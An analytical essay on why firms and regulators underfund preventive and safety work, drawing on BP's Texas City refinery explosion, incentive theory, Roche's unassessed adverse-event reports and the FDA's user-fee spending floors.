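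The executives said what they would do, which may differ from what they have done. But they had little reason to exaggerate their willingness to harm their own companies, so the figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

Graham (2022), in *Presidential Address*, adds a reason why long-range work is vulnerable even when no target is near. Finance chiefs told him that their plans were reliable only two years ahead, and that they focused on current profits when changing investment plans. The value of a ten-year research programme therefore rests mostly on forecasts they don't trust. Graham also found that firms often keep simple rules that have worked well enough in the past. This inertia may protect a ring-fenced budget, but only once it has become a habit.

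### When the banks stop lending

In December 2008, Campello, Graham and Harvey surveyed the finance chiefs of 1,050 companies in America, Europe and Asia. Nearly 60% of the 569 American firms said the credit crunch had constrained them. According to *Slash in corporate investment creating long-term problems* (2009), the constrained firms planned to cut marketing by 33%, research and development by 22%, dividends by 14% and employment by 11%. They planned to cut operating costs roughly twice as deeply as firms that could still borrow.

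Lenders avoid weak companies, and weak companies have other reasons to cut spending, so the shortage of credit may account for only part of this difference. Still, the constrained firms' planned cuts are what one would expect if they were looking for discretionary spending to cut. In percentage terms, they planned to cut research twice as much as jobs, and marketing three times as much as jobs.

Of the constrained firms, 86% also said they had bypassed attractive investments, about twice the proportion among unconstrained firms. This makes it harder to argue that the constrained firms had simply run out of good ideas, as Schnure believed the oil companies had.

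### Injuries and accidents

Spending figures don't reveal whether a firm has cut waste or something that kept people safe. For that, researchers need records of harm.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines later had higher accident rates, most clearly among the smaller carriers. Because the study compared accidents with earlier profits, the result can't simply reflect crashes driving passengers away. Poor management could still explain the result by causing both losses and accidents.

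In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) used injury records from individual American workplaces and found higher injury rates at firms that just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts than at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Poor management is a less convincing explanation here, because if it were the whole explanation, the firms that missed their forecasts should have had the highest injury rates.

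The firms that barely met their targets had made unusual cuts in discretionary spending, but they had also increased employees' workloads. Some of the extra injuries may therefore have come from haste and tiredness, which a ring-fenced safety budget would not have prevented. The link between barely meeting targets and injuries was weaker where unions had a stronger presence and where injury claims had more effect on the firm's insurance premiums. Both findings suggest that managers cut less when they expect unions or insurers to respond.

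The best evidence that a firm's finances themselves affect workplace safety comes from Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016). They used several methods to isolate changes in a firm's finances from other changes at its workplaces, and found that injury rates rose when firms lost cash and fell when they gained it. This two-way pattern supports a causal reading better than a comparison of rich and poor firms would, because a windfall doesn't make a badly run firm well run. They also found that firm value fell substantially as injury rates rose, which suggests that saving money on safety can leave even shareholders worse off.

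None of these studies traces a particular safety budget from head office to an accident. Investigators did that at Texas City, with access to thousands of internal documents.

### BP's Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a processing unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The tower overflowed into an old disposal system that vented to the open air. The resulting vapour cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traces the accident back through more than a decade of spending decisions.

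BP acquired the Texas City refinery when it merged with Amoco at the end of 1998. Amoco had already been cutting costs, and a later internal review by BP found that maintenance spending had fallen by 41% between 1992 and 1999. In 1999, BP's chief executive told business units to cut their cash costs by at least 25% from 1998 levels by 2001, and the head of refining told his managers that the target was a directive. Merritt (2007), who chaired the Board, told Congress that this across-the-board cut was particularly imprudent given the age and condition of some of the plants. A head office that was picking winners would have examined each refinery first, but BP's own review concluded that the cuts had not taken account of Texas City's maintenance needs.

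Texas City reduced its fixed costs by 23% in a year. Its managers cut:

- maintenance, engineering, supervision and inspection staff
- planned shutdowns for repairs
- the central training organisation and training courses
- fire drills and safety committee meetings.

They also cut capital spending on safe operation and on compliance with health, safety and environmental law by $33 million, or 45%, even though this spending had a legal purpose.

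One BP refinery head thought the 1999 cost-cutting target was unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to implement it in full. At Texas City, according to the internal review, the custom was to "accept cost reductions without challenge". That changed in 2002, when a new site director found that the equipment was deteriorating and ordered a study. The study recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance. Within months, a senior refining executive in London announced that the business was in "crisis mode". The manager of the part of the refinery that later exploded told supervisors to stop new training courses but not to compromise safety.

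In 2004 the refinery made a profit of more than $1 billion, its highest ever and the most of any BP refinery. Three workers died in accidents there that year. Late in the year, BP's refining executives still asked for another 25% cut in the 2005 budget. The head of the refinery objected that this was too deep and asked them to restore money for safety and maintenance. They restored less than half of the cut.

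The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the executives had comparisons that seemed to justify their position. A BP team calculated that Texas City produced 10% of the company's worldwide refining profits while using 18% of its refining capital for environmental and safety compliance. Solomon Associates, a consultancy whose figures refineries use to compare themselves with competitors, showed that Texas City spent more on maintenance than similar plants. The refinery's managers aimed to close the 25% gap. But an old plant in poor repair may need more maintenance than its competitors, and Solomon's comparisons did not cover the prevention of explosions and major leaks.

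Maintenance spending at BP's refinery rose by 33% in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Someone who looked only at the total could have concluded that BP was taking better care of the refinery.

Bonuses passed the pressure further down the firm. Cost savings determined 50% of the site's bonus, and safety, measured by ordinary injury rates, determined 10%. In 2003, managers stopped counting completed tasks for preventing major accidents in the bonus formula. Staff completed 95% of those tasks in 2002 and 79% in 2004.

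The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting, failure to invest and pressure to keep producing had impaired safety, and it connected spending decisions to specific weaknesses on the day of the accident. The central training staff had shrunk from 28 to eight, and operators had no simulators for practising a dangerous start-up. Nobody had assigned the extra control-room operator that an earlier staffing review had recommended. In 2002, engineers had proposed connecting the disposal system to a flare, which would have burned off escaping vapour safely, but BP chose a cheaper option.

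The Board also blamed factors other than the cuts. Managers had put occupied trailers as close as 121 feet to the vent and failed to clear people from the area before the start-up. Operators had communicated poorly at shift changes and were probably exhausted after working 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row. Amoco had installed a similar disposal system without a flare in 1997, before BP's first 25% target. A larger budget might not have fixed the tower, since most of the extra money the refinery secured went to docks, storage tanks and utilities.

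The 2005 cut had been in force for less than three months when the unit exploded, so the earlier cuts probably contributed more to the accident. When harm is delayed like this, the people who save the money are often not the ones who face the consequences. Texas City had nine plant managers between 1997 and the accident. Consultants who surveyed the workforce shortly before it reported that managers found it easier to avoid spending on equipment because the harm might occur on "someone else's watch".

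A BP spokesman told the Oil & Gas Journal that the company agreed the accident had been preventable but did not understand the basis for some of the Board's preliminary comments (*Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*). BP later disagreed with parts of the final report without saying which (Dittrick 2007, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*). Without an identical refinery whose budget was not cut, no one can say for certain how much the cuts mattered. However, the evidence linking missing trainers and an unimproved vent to the accident is more specific than any correlation between profits and accidents could be.

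The Board asked the American workplace safety regulator, OSHA, to require firms to review budget cuts and staffing changes that might affect the prevention of major accidents. BP already had a policy of assessing how organisational changes would affect safety, but managers at Texas City had generally not followed it.

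## Why preventive work loses to work that ships

Pay, promotion and deadlines can draw people away from preventive work that they and their managers sincerely value. Before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the site's bonus scheme rewarded cost savings more than safety, even though nobody running the refinery wanted an accident.

### Paying for what can be counted

A factory that pays a worker for each part he makes gives him a reason to neglect his machine. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a general model of this problem, in which an employee divides his effort between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. An invented example shows the logic:

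1. An engineer is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how he divides them. His firm asks for 30 hours on new features, each worth £100 to it, and ten on hunting for security flaws, each worth £300. It gains £6,000 a week.
2. The firm can count the features he finishes. It can't tell how hard he hunts for flaws, because a week without discoveries may mean that there were none or that he barely looked.
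3. To get more features, the firm offers him a bonus of £10 for each hour's worth. An hour spent on flaws now costs him £10.
4. He spends all his time on features and works five extra hours to earn more. The firm gains £4,500, less £450 in bonuses.

If a firm pays an engineer a bonus of even £1 an hour for work that ships, looking for flaws becomes the worse-paid choice. He will divide his time as the firm wishes only if an extra hour on either task pays him the same, and the firm can't pay for his effort to find flaws because it can't observe it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best bonus for the measured one is zero.

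Few real engineers would abandon security work for £10 an hour. The model produces this extreme result because it assumes that an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. If writing features made flaws easier to find, a bonus for features could help with both.

Fast-food chains fit the theory. Franchisees own the long-term value of their restaurants and, according to Holmstrom and Milgrom, kept at least 90% of extra sales after royalties. Managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profits. A large sales bonus might have tempted those managers to let their restaurants run down, though chains may have had other reasons for paying them a flat salary.

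### Problems that never happened

Firms that abolish bonuses still reward visible work in other ways. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of firms trying to improve how they worked. Its title comes from a remark by an engineer at a car company. A project leader told the researchers that the company's culture "rewards the heroes", meaning people who rescue projects in trouble, and that this explained the leader's own rise. Such people eventually take the senior posts and promote others like themselves.

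The delay before neglect does any harm also misleads managers. A supervisor who postpones maintenance gets more output immediately, while the machines take months to deteriorate. Repenning and Sterman imagine managers who press each employee for another six hours of productive work a week. The staff find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. The managers see only the six hours, so they think the pressure produced three times as much extra effort as it did. When output later falls, they conclude that people are slacking again.

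In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont discovered that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. Mechanics were so busy fixing breakdowns that they had little time to prevent new ones.

Getting out of this trap raises a plant's costs before it lowers them, because the plant has to keep repairing breakdowns while it pays for more prevention. At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of an improvement programme. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team, whose members had known for eight years how to stop the refinery burning off butane, did so in two weeks for $5,000, which saved $1.5 million a year.

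The threat of closure may have motivated Lima's staff as much as the programme did. Du Pont offers a better comparison. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted a similar programme and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that didn't. Even so, the plants that took part may have had keener managers.

### How one bad week becomes permanent

In this simplified, invented example, a team has 100 hours a week and normally spends 60 on repairs and 40 on prevention. Repairs can't wait, so any extra repair work comes out of prevention. One week, an unexpected fault adds ten hours of repairs. The table shows what happens if each skipped hour of prevention adds 1.5 hours of repairs the following week, and if it adds only 0.5.

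| Week | Repairs needed (1.5 hours added) | Prevention done | Repairs needed (0.5 hours added) | Prevention done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| 2 | 75 | 25 | 65 | 35 |
| 3 | 82.5 | 17.5 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 93.75 | 6.25 | 61.25 | 38.75 |
| 5 | 110.6 | 0 | 60.6 | 39.4 |

At 0.5, repairs return to 60 hours. At 1.5, prevention stops in the fifth week, and from then on the team needs 120 hours a week for repairs alone, even though the original fault is long gone. Ten hours of overtime in the first week would have prevented this, but by the fourth week it would have taken nearly 34.

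In this example, the size of the overload affects only how fast prevention collapses. At 1.5, a single extra hour would also end all prevention, in the eleventh week. *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development* (Repenning, 2001) simulates a more realistic case in which the size of the overload matters. The simulated firm launches a product every year and takes two years to develop each one. Early work, such as finding out what customers want, prevents design mistakes later. When time is short, engineers work first on the product nearest its launch. One project manager explained that missing a launch was "the only thing they shoot you for".

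Repenning increased the firm's workload for one year and then returned it to normal. After a 20% increase the firm recovered, but after a 25% increase it never did. It had skipped so much early work that the next product was full of mistakes, and correcting them left even less time for early work on the product after that.

A firm is vulnerable in this way if it has enough capacity to finish its products when it does the early work, but not enough to handle the extra rework when it skips it. Suppose a product needs 50 early tasks and 100 design tasks. If the engineers do all the early tasks, 20% of design tasks have to be redone, compared with 50% if they do none. Redone tasks go wrong at the same rate, so the design takes 100/(1 − 0.2) = 125 tasks in the first case and 100/(1 − 0.5) = 200 in the second. Counting the 50 early tasks, the product takes 175 tasks with the early work and 200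 without it.

A firm that can do more than 200 tasks a year will always recover. Repenning's equation implies that a firm with capacity for 190 has to complete more than about 17% of its early work in the bad year to recover, and a firm with capacity for 180 has to complete more than about 45%. Losing about 5% of its capacity therefore makes the firm much more fragile, even though it can still do all its work in a normal year. Repenning recommends keeping some engineers' time free for this reason, but spare time is an obvious target for a manager looking for savings.

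The simulation assumes fixed launch dates, so a firm that can postpone a launch has another way to escape the trap. Repenning argues that managers seldom learn to avoid it, because they see the rescued product immediately but don't see the damage to subsequent products until much later. He cites laboratory experiments in which people in charge of fighting a simulated forest fire let their own headquarters burn down.

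### Drift towards the edge

Prevention can also decline without an initial overload. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) described people at work as operating within three limits, beyond which the firm goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unbearable, or accidents happen. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier methods to avoid overwork. People constantly vary how they do their jobs and tend to keep the variations that save money or effort, so working practices gradually move towards the point where accidents happen.

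People may not notice this drift if a system has several layers of protection. Suppose a chemical tank has an alarm, a relief valve and a daily inspection. If the alarm breaks, nothing happens, because the other two still work. An inspector who starts skipping Fridays doesn't know the alarm is broken, and the safety of his shortcut depends on what other people have neglected. Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987, where separate decisions about passenger numbers, lorry loads, timetables and docking combined to make the accident possible.

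Rasmussen's evidence came largely from accident investigations, including court reports on Zeebrugge and on the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. These investigations describe in detail how reasonable decisions added up to a disaster. But courts don't investigate firms that faced the same pressure and had no accident. Rasmussen also observed that workers hardly ever follow rules to the letter, even in nuclear power stations, so an investigator can find broken rules after almost any accident, whether or not the firm had become more dangerous over time.

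The theory is hard to test because nobody knows exactly where the third limit is until someone crosses it. If a firm has no accident, a believer in drift can say it hasn't drifted far enough yet. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift, which shows that the theory is coherent but not that real firms behave this way. Cohn and Wardlaw's finding that injuries rose when firms lost cash is better evidence that financial pressure affects safety, though it doesn't show gradual drift. Researchers could test the theory directly by following many firms for years and checking whether overdue inspections and broken alarms accumulate faster in those under more pressure.

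### When less prevention is better

Some preventive budgets should shrink. In the 100-hour example, if each skipped hour of prevention adds only half an hour of repairs, the team could stop prevention altogether, spend 80 hours a week on repairs and have 20 to spare. Prevention therefore recovers by itself after a crunch when it takes more hours than it saves, and collapses when it saves more than it takes. This calculation counts only the team's time. The harm that failures do to customers may still justify prevention that takes more hours than it saves.

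Preventive work can also be useless or aimed at the wrong problem. Rae and Alexander argue in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* that safety activities can reassure people without good reason. A yearly review that approves every design would be an example. In an experiment in *Preferences for Prevention* (2023), people assumed that costly disasters needed costly prevention, even when the researchers told them otherwise. They paid too much to prevent large disasters that had cheap solutions, and failed to prevent smaller ones.

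A quiet period may mean that the danger really is low. In Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?*, the management researcher Francisco Polidoro says that a period without serious errors doesn't justify a weaker focus on safety. That is right for rare disasters, such as explosions, but too strict for common failures, such as pump breakdowns, because a manager can learn much more from five years without a common failure. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a plant is safe, with a 1% yearly chance of an accident, or unsafe, with a 10% chance. After five years without an accident, she should raise the probability that it is safe from 50% to about 62%. If the yearly chances are 0.1% and 1%, she should raise it only to about 51%.

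### What can stop the slide

A visible accident makes the value of prevention obvious for a while. IT security spending, for example, often follows breaches. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) found that serious errors push firms towards safety and away from aims such as efficiency and innovation. The study covered 146 pharmaceutical firms from 1997 to 2004, according to *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* (Becker's Hospital Review). After a serious drug error, the firms ran more extensive clinical trials and published more about the results. Their attention to safety later faded as the press lost interest and new products or cost cuts came to seem more urgent.

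Even this temporary response isn't certain. *Driven to Distraction* calls the research on whether organisations learn from failure inconclusive and even conflicting. It argues that failures blamed on human error take up much of an organisation's limited attention. A firm busy correcting one person's mistake may have less time to look for other weaknesses.

Leading indicators are measurements that can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt, such as the number of overdue inspections or unfixed security flaws. They make some preventive work countable, so a firm can reward it alongside sales. Rasmussen thought the most promising approach was to identify the limits of safe operation and make them visible to the people working near them. He expected safety campaigns to work only while firms kept them up, because the pressure to save money and effort never stops.

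People can also improve an indicator without doing what it is supposed to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her pupils the answers to a state test in order to improve her performance rating. A security team judged on how many flaws it closes could similarly choose the easy ones.

If a firm can't measure preventive work well, it can give that work to people who do nothing else. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by removing the rewards for competing tasks. In their model, the employer should give the tasks that are hardest to measure to one person and those that are easiest to measure to another. The firm can then pay the second person a large bonus without tempting the first to neglect anything. A job reserved for security works this way if the person in it can't earn credit by building features.

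Separate posts can't cover all preventive work. The engineer who writes a feature also decides how carefully to write it, and a security specialist who finds a flaw may need that engineer to fix it. A boss whose career depends on launches can also move the specialist to other work, most easily when prevention has succeeded and the specialist seems to have little to do. A member of Du Pont's maintenance project warned that "as soon as you get the problems down, people will be taken away". Company-wide job cuts later weakened the programme. Reserving 40 security posts protects against this only if the number doesn't depend on how many flaws the team found last year.

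## Pharmacovigilance: spending tied to the right to sell

A company needs a marketing authorisation, a licence for one particular medicine, before it can sell that medicine in the European Union. The licence brings duties that last as long as the medicine is on sale, including pharmacovigilance (safety monitoring). An executive looking for savings can't treat the drug safety department as discretionary spending, because the company's right to sell depends on the department's work. A research team that loses its chips can only complain or leave, but a regulator can fine a drug company that neglects safety monitoring, or stop it selling the medicine.

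Monitoring has to continue after approval because clinical trials are too small to reveal rare harms. If a medicine causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of finding no cases. Once a million people have taken the medicine, it will have harmed about 100 of them.

### What a company must do once a medicine is on sale

Suppose a pharmacist tells a company that a patient taking its blood-pressure tablets has developed liver failure. The company's staff check that the report isn't a duplicate, ask for missing details, code the illness in standard terms and send the case to EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects. EU Directive 2001/83/EC gives them 15 days for a serious reaction and 90 days for a non-serious one. They can't wait for proof that the tablets caused the liver failure, because the duty covers suspected reactions.

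A single case is rarely conclusive, so the company also looks for signals, patterns that suggest a new or changed risk. It writes periodic reports weighing the medicine's benefits against its risks, and updates the patient leaflet when the evidence changes.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012) sets minimum standards for pharmacovigilance. A company must have "sufficient competent and appropriately qualified and trained personnel", but the regulation gives no headcount, sum of money or share of sales. The company has to provide whatever the work needs, so if the number of reports doubles, it must find more staff or a quicker way of handling them. Unlike a fixed budget, this duty doesn't shrink relative to the firm as the firm grows, but it leaves plenty of room to argue about what is sufficient.

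Each company must also appoint a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance and give regulators that person's name. The regulation requires the company to give her enough authority to influence how the safety system performs. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2012), she should be able to change the system, trigger an audit and see any information she considers relevant. If the company plans to buy another firm's medicines, managers should tell her early so that she can work out how the purchase would affect the system.

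Executives can't quietly take back this authority, as they could a research director's, because they have to describe it in a file that inspectors read. But they still decide how many staff the qualified person gets. If she thinks she needs ten more, she can document the problem and warn her managers that the company may be breaking the law, which is a much stronger argument than most department heads have in a budget meeting.

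### What inspectors can check

The pharmacovigilance system master file must cover every medicine the company has a licence to sell. It describes who does the pharmacovigilance work, where they do it, how the company trains them and which tasks it has given to contractors. The company must keep a record there of any departure from its procedures until it has resolved the problem. People with no responsibility for the work must audit it regularly, and the company must list both scheduled and completed audits.

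The draft guidance, known as Module I, uses "shall" for legal requirements and "should" for advice on how to meet them. It uses "shall" for having enough trained staff and "should" for the broader statement that managers are responsible for adequate resources. An inspector therefore has a stronger basis for objecting to a shortage of trained staff than to a small budget.

Staff lists and training certificates show that a company has qualified staff, but not that they have enough time. Late reports, overdue audits and unresolved problems are better signs of a shortage. However, a company can clear a backlog by giving each case less thought, and an inspector would have to reread the cases to notice.

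In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) chooses companies for routine inspection according to the risk to patients. It also inspects companies after serious earlier findings or when it receives worrying information. Inspectors who find a problem usually ask the company for a plan to correct it and may return to check whether the company has followed the plan. Some breaches of pharmacovigilance duties are also crimes under British law.

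For medicines with an EU-wide licence, the European Commission can fine a company up to 5% of its annual EU turnover for an intentional or negligent breach, and up to 0.5% for withholding information from an inquiry or giving misleading answers. The High Court's *Roche v SOS for Health* (2014) describes these powers and the first case in which the authorities used the procedure.

### Roche and the 80,000 reports

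Genentech, the American subsidiary of the Swiss drug company Roche, ran a programme called Access Solutions that helped patients and doctors with insurance cover and funding for its medicines. Programme staff, including employees of the contractor McKesson, sometimes heard about side effects. They also recorded every patient's death, whatever the cause, because the programme handled insurance payments and deliveries of medicine.

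MHRA inspectors carried out a routine inspection of Roche's British headquarters between January and March 2012. According to the European Medicines Agency (2012), Roche identified some 80,000 reports from the American programme that nobody had evaluated to decide whether they should be reported to EU authorities as suspected side effects, including 15,161 reports of deaths. Some of the reports dated back to 1997, according to Drug Discovery News. Roche had not put the reports in its global safety database (Wise, 2012, *European drug agency criticises Roche for failing to report adverse reactions*).

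Genentech makes cancer treatments, and many people with cancer die of the disease, so the number of deaths does not show how many the drugs caused. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which oversees medicines with an EU-wide licence, said there was no evidence at that point that patients had been harmed, and that doctors might already have reported some of the cases to the authorities. But nobody could know whether the deaths pointed to a safety problem until someone had assessed them.

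The inspectors classed three of their findings as critical, the most serious grade. In July the MHRA decided not to refer the case for criminal investigation. At the Commission's request, the EMA opened an infringement procedure in October 2012 concerning 19 Roche medicines. It had never run such a procedure and had no inspectors of its own, so the MHRA lent it a member of staff.

Between May and July 2013, Roche told the EMA that Genentech had found about 1.2 million more records from Access Solutions that might contain safety information. The MHRA inspected Roche and Genentech again that autumn and reported two more critical findings. It said that Roche had cooperated fully but had not been fully diligent in carrying out the corrections it had agreed to. The company had not finished these corrections in 18 months, even with regulators watching and a large fine possible.

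Roche challenged the second inspection in court, arguing that the MHRA had been gathering evidence for a quasi-criminal case without properly warning the company, which could otherwise have taken legal advice and perhaps stayed silent. Monckton Chambers' *Medicines Regulator's Inspection of Roche was lawful, says Court of Appeal* (2015) reports that the court ruled in December 2015 that the inspection and the sharing of its results had been lawful. A ruling for Roche could have made routine inspections less useful, since they rely on companies being open. Roche had told the High Court that the industry usually responded to such inspections with deferential cooperation.

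Meanwhile, the Commission had sent the case back to the EMA for further inquiries and received the final report in July 2016. It closed the case in December 2017, almost six years after the first inspection. The European Medicines Agency's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche* records that the Commission did so after considering the evidence and Roche's remedial work. Roche paid no fine. The maximum had been about $685 million, according to European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine*.

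Taylor (2017), in *European Regulatory Roundup*, summarises the Commission's stated reasons. Roche had accepted the findings, corrected the failings and committed to longer-term improvements. The EMA's safety committee had also found no reason to change the terms of the medicines' licences, so the neglected information did not seem to have affected the balance of benefits and risks.

### Was the department short of money?

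The public evidence doesn't establish that Roche underfunded a legally protected department. The High Court's detailed account of the case mentions no budget cut or shortage of staff. Roche said the errors were unintentional (Manufacturing Chemist, *Regulators probe Roche over drug safety reporting*, 2012).

Roche seems more likely to have missed the 80,000 reports because its working definition of pharmacovigilance was too narrow. It could have funded every post in its drug safety department and still missed them, because a call centre that handles insurance claims doesn't look like part of that department. Sheffield's council, by contrast, stretched the definition of public health until the reserved money paid for other services.

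This can't be the whole explanation, because the MHRA's inspectors also found problems with the evaluation and reporting of about 23,000 suspected reactions from Roche's ordinary reporting systems and about 600 from clinical trials. Understaffing, bad software or unclear procedures could each have caused such failures. Comparing staffing with the number of incoming reports for each year would help to decide between these explanations.

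The lack of a fine can also be read in more than one way. A fine in 2017 would have punished a company that had already corrected its mistakes, and might have made others less willing to admit theirs. But a company that reads about the case may conclude that it can neglect its duties and escape punishment by cooperating once inspectors arrive. If it puts the chance that inspectors will find a serious failure at 10%, and the chance that such a finding will lead to the maximum fine at 10%, a possible fine of $685 million has an expected cost of less than $7 million. A large company might save that much by neglecting the work for a few years.

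Besides the fines, Roche had to bear the cost of going back through the neglected records. At a hypothetical $50 of staff time per record, checking 1.2 million would cost $60 million. A company that saves money by leaving reports unread may therefore have to pay to read them later, in a hurry and under supervision.

The leniency also depended partly on luck. The Commission said in 2017 that the unread reports contained no important warning, but nobody at Roche could have known this while the reports were piling up. If one of the medicines had been causing deaths, more patients might have died because of the neglect, and Roche might have been treated less leniently.

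### Does the law protect only what officials can count?

People often complain that regulated companies do the work inspectors can count and neglect the rest. Pharmacovigilance looks like a good example. An inspector can easily check whether a company sent a report within 15 days, but it is much harder to judge whether a physician thought carefully about 200 reports and asked the right question about them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that effort will shift from careful review to meeting deadlines.

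Budgets would be the best test, but companies rarely publish what they spend on pharmacovigilance, let alone how they divide it. Pfizer staff who tested automation software wrote in 2019 that processing individual cases could take up to two-thirds of a company's drug safety resources. This is an upper estimate from people with an interest in automating the work, so it is a rough guide to large companies, not an industry average.

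A hypothetical company with £9 million a year for drug safety shows why the split matters, because it has to process every report before it spends anything on analysis.

| Reports a year | Cost of processing each report | Total processing cost | Left for analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | £60 | £6 million | £3 million |
| 125,000 | £60 | £7.5 million | £1.5 million |
| 125,000 | £40 | £5 million | £4 million |

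When the number of reports rises by 25%, handling them crowds out half the money for analysis within the same protected department, even though nobody has cut the budget and the company still meets its deadlines.

The last row shows what happens if the company processes reports more cheaply, by hiring a contractor or using AI to read them and fill in the forms. In the Pfizer test, which used software from three suppliers, AI proved feasible for some of this work. The savings could raise spending on analysis to £4 million, or the finance director might cut the whole budget to £6.5 million and leave analysis at £1.5 million. The company could meet the reporting deadlines either way, so the effect of better tools on patient safety depends on whether the savings go to analysis.

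Outsourcing adds a further difficulty because the company remains legally responsible for the work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) tightened the EU's rules. Del Castillo's *EU Pharmacovigilance* explains that contracts must now set out each side's role and how they will exchange data. Contractors must also accept audits and can't subcontract the work without written consent. The changes have applied in full since February 2026. Sidley's *Adapting to Change Key Compliance Risks Under the Revised EU Pharmacovigilance Rules* (2025) reports that many companies find them complex, although the Commission intended to reduce paperwork.

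These rules would help if a company knew that its contractor was doing safety work but supervised it badly. They might not have helped with Access Solutions, because Genentech had hired McKesson to deal with insurance, and someone would first have had to notice that people who answer calls about insurance will hear about side effects. The 2012 draft guidance did recommend considering training for staff in sales, legal affairs and other departments whose work might affect drug safety.

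The same amendment changed the rules on signals. From 2018, companies searched EudraVigilance for signals concerning a limited number of active substances as part of a pilot. The pilot has now ended, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466*. Companies still have a general duty to monitor their medicines' benefits and risks.

The complaint is too simple. The law requires companies to evaluate all information about risks scientifically, and the draft guidance lists signal detection as a critical process alongside the handling of individual reports. Inspectors can ask how a company investigated a concern and who made the decision, because the company must keep records of both. Roche also did not reliably do the countable part, since tens of thousands of reports went unassessed or had other problems. A count is useful only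 if someone checks that nothing is missing from it, because a company that submits 99% of its recorded cases on time may look excellent while 80,000 others sit in an insurance database.

### When the regulator's own money is ring-fenced

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows what can happen alongside a protected budget. The case involves public money, so a private firm's managers would face different pressures. But Congress tried to prevent the same kinds of evasion.

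By the early 1990s, drug companies were complaining that the FDA took too long to review new medicines. Congress responded in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which charges the companies fees to help fund reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2002) explains that the FDA could spend the fees only on activities necessary for reviewing applications, which excluded monitoring medicines already on sale.

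The fees would have achieved little if Congress or the FDA had responded by cutting the taxpayers' money that already went to reviews. The law therefore set conditions that the FDA had to meet each year before it could collect and spend any fees. The FDA's financial report for 2006 lists them:

- Congress had to give the agency as a whole more public money for salaries and expenses than it had in 1997, after adjusting for inflation.
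- Congress had to specify the fee revenue in its spending laws.
- The FDA had to spend at least as much public money on drug review as it had in 1997, again adjusted for inflation and within certain tolerances.

The spending floor in the last condition addresses crowding out. The FDA spent $147,959,689 of public money on drug review in 1997. It multiplied this by 1.1042 to adjust for inflation, which gave a floor of about $163 million for 2002. If it had spent well below that, it would have lost the right to collect fees, which brought in $316 million in 2006. An official moving $10 million of public money out of drug review would have risked losing many times that amount in fees.

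The American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, credits the design with keeping fees from replacing taxpayers' money. But the design also makes everything outside drug review easier to cut. For example, an agency with $100 million of public money might spend $50 million on drug review, $40 million on food safety and $10 million on monitoring medicines already on sale. If its costs rise by 10% and its public funding doesn't change, the floor for drug review rises to $55 million. If Congress also insists that food safety keep its $40 million, only $5 million remains for monitoring, half the original amount.

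The condition on the agency's total funding doesn't prevent this, because the total can stay above its 1997 level while money moves between activities. Congress might also raise the total and reserve the entire increase for food safety.

Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that drug review had taken a growing share of the FDA's money and staff since the fees began, leaving a smaller share for other activities. Some of that shift came from the new fees, which Congress intended for drug review, and a smaller share of a larger total isn't necessarily a cut. But the FDA also had to cover rising pay without letting its public spending on reviews fall below the required minimum, so its other activities had to absorb more of the pressure.

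Faster reviews also increased the need for monitoring. If the FDA approves more medicines a year, it soon has more on the market to monitor. A fee that pays for approval but not for later monitoring therefore adds work for a department whose budget is not protected.

Congress relaxed the restriction in stages. In 2002 it allowed the FDA to spend fees on collecting and reviewing safety information for up to three years after approving a medicine. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress also authorised more funding for the office of drug safety. It still had to provide that money in its annual spending laws. Three years is also too short to detect harms that appear after long use, or that emerge when doctors begin to prescribe an old medicine to new kinds of patients.

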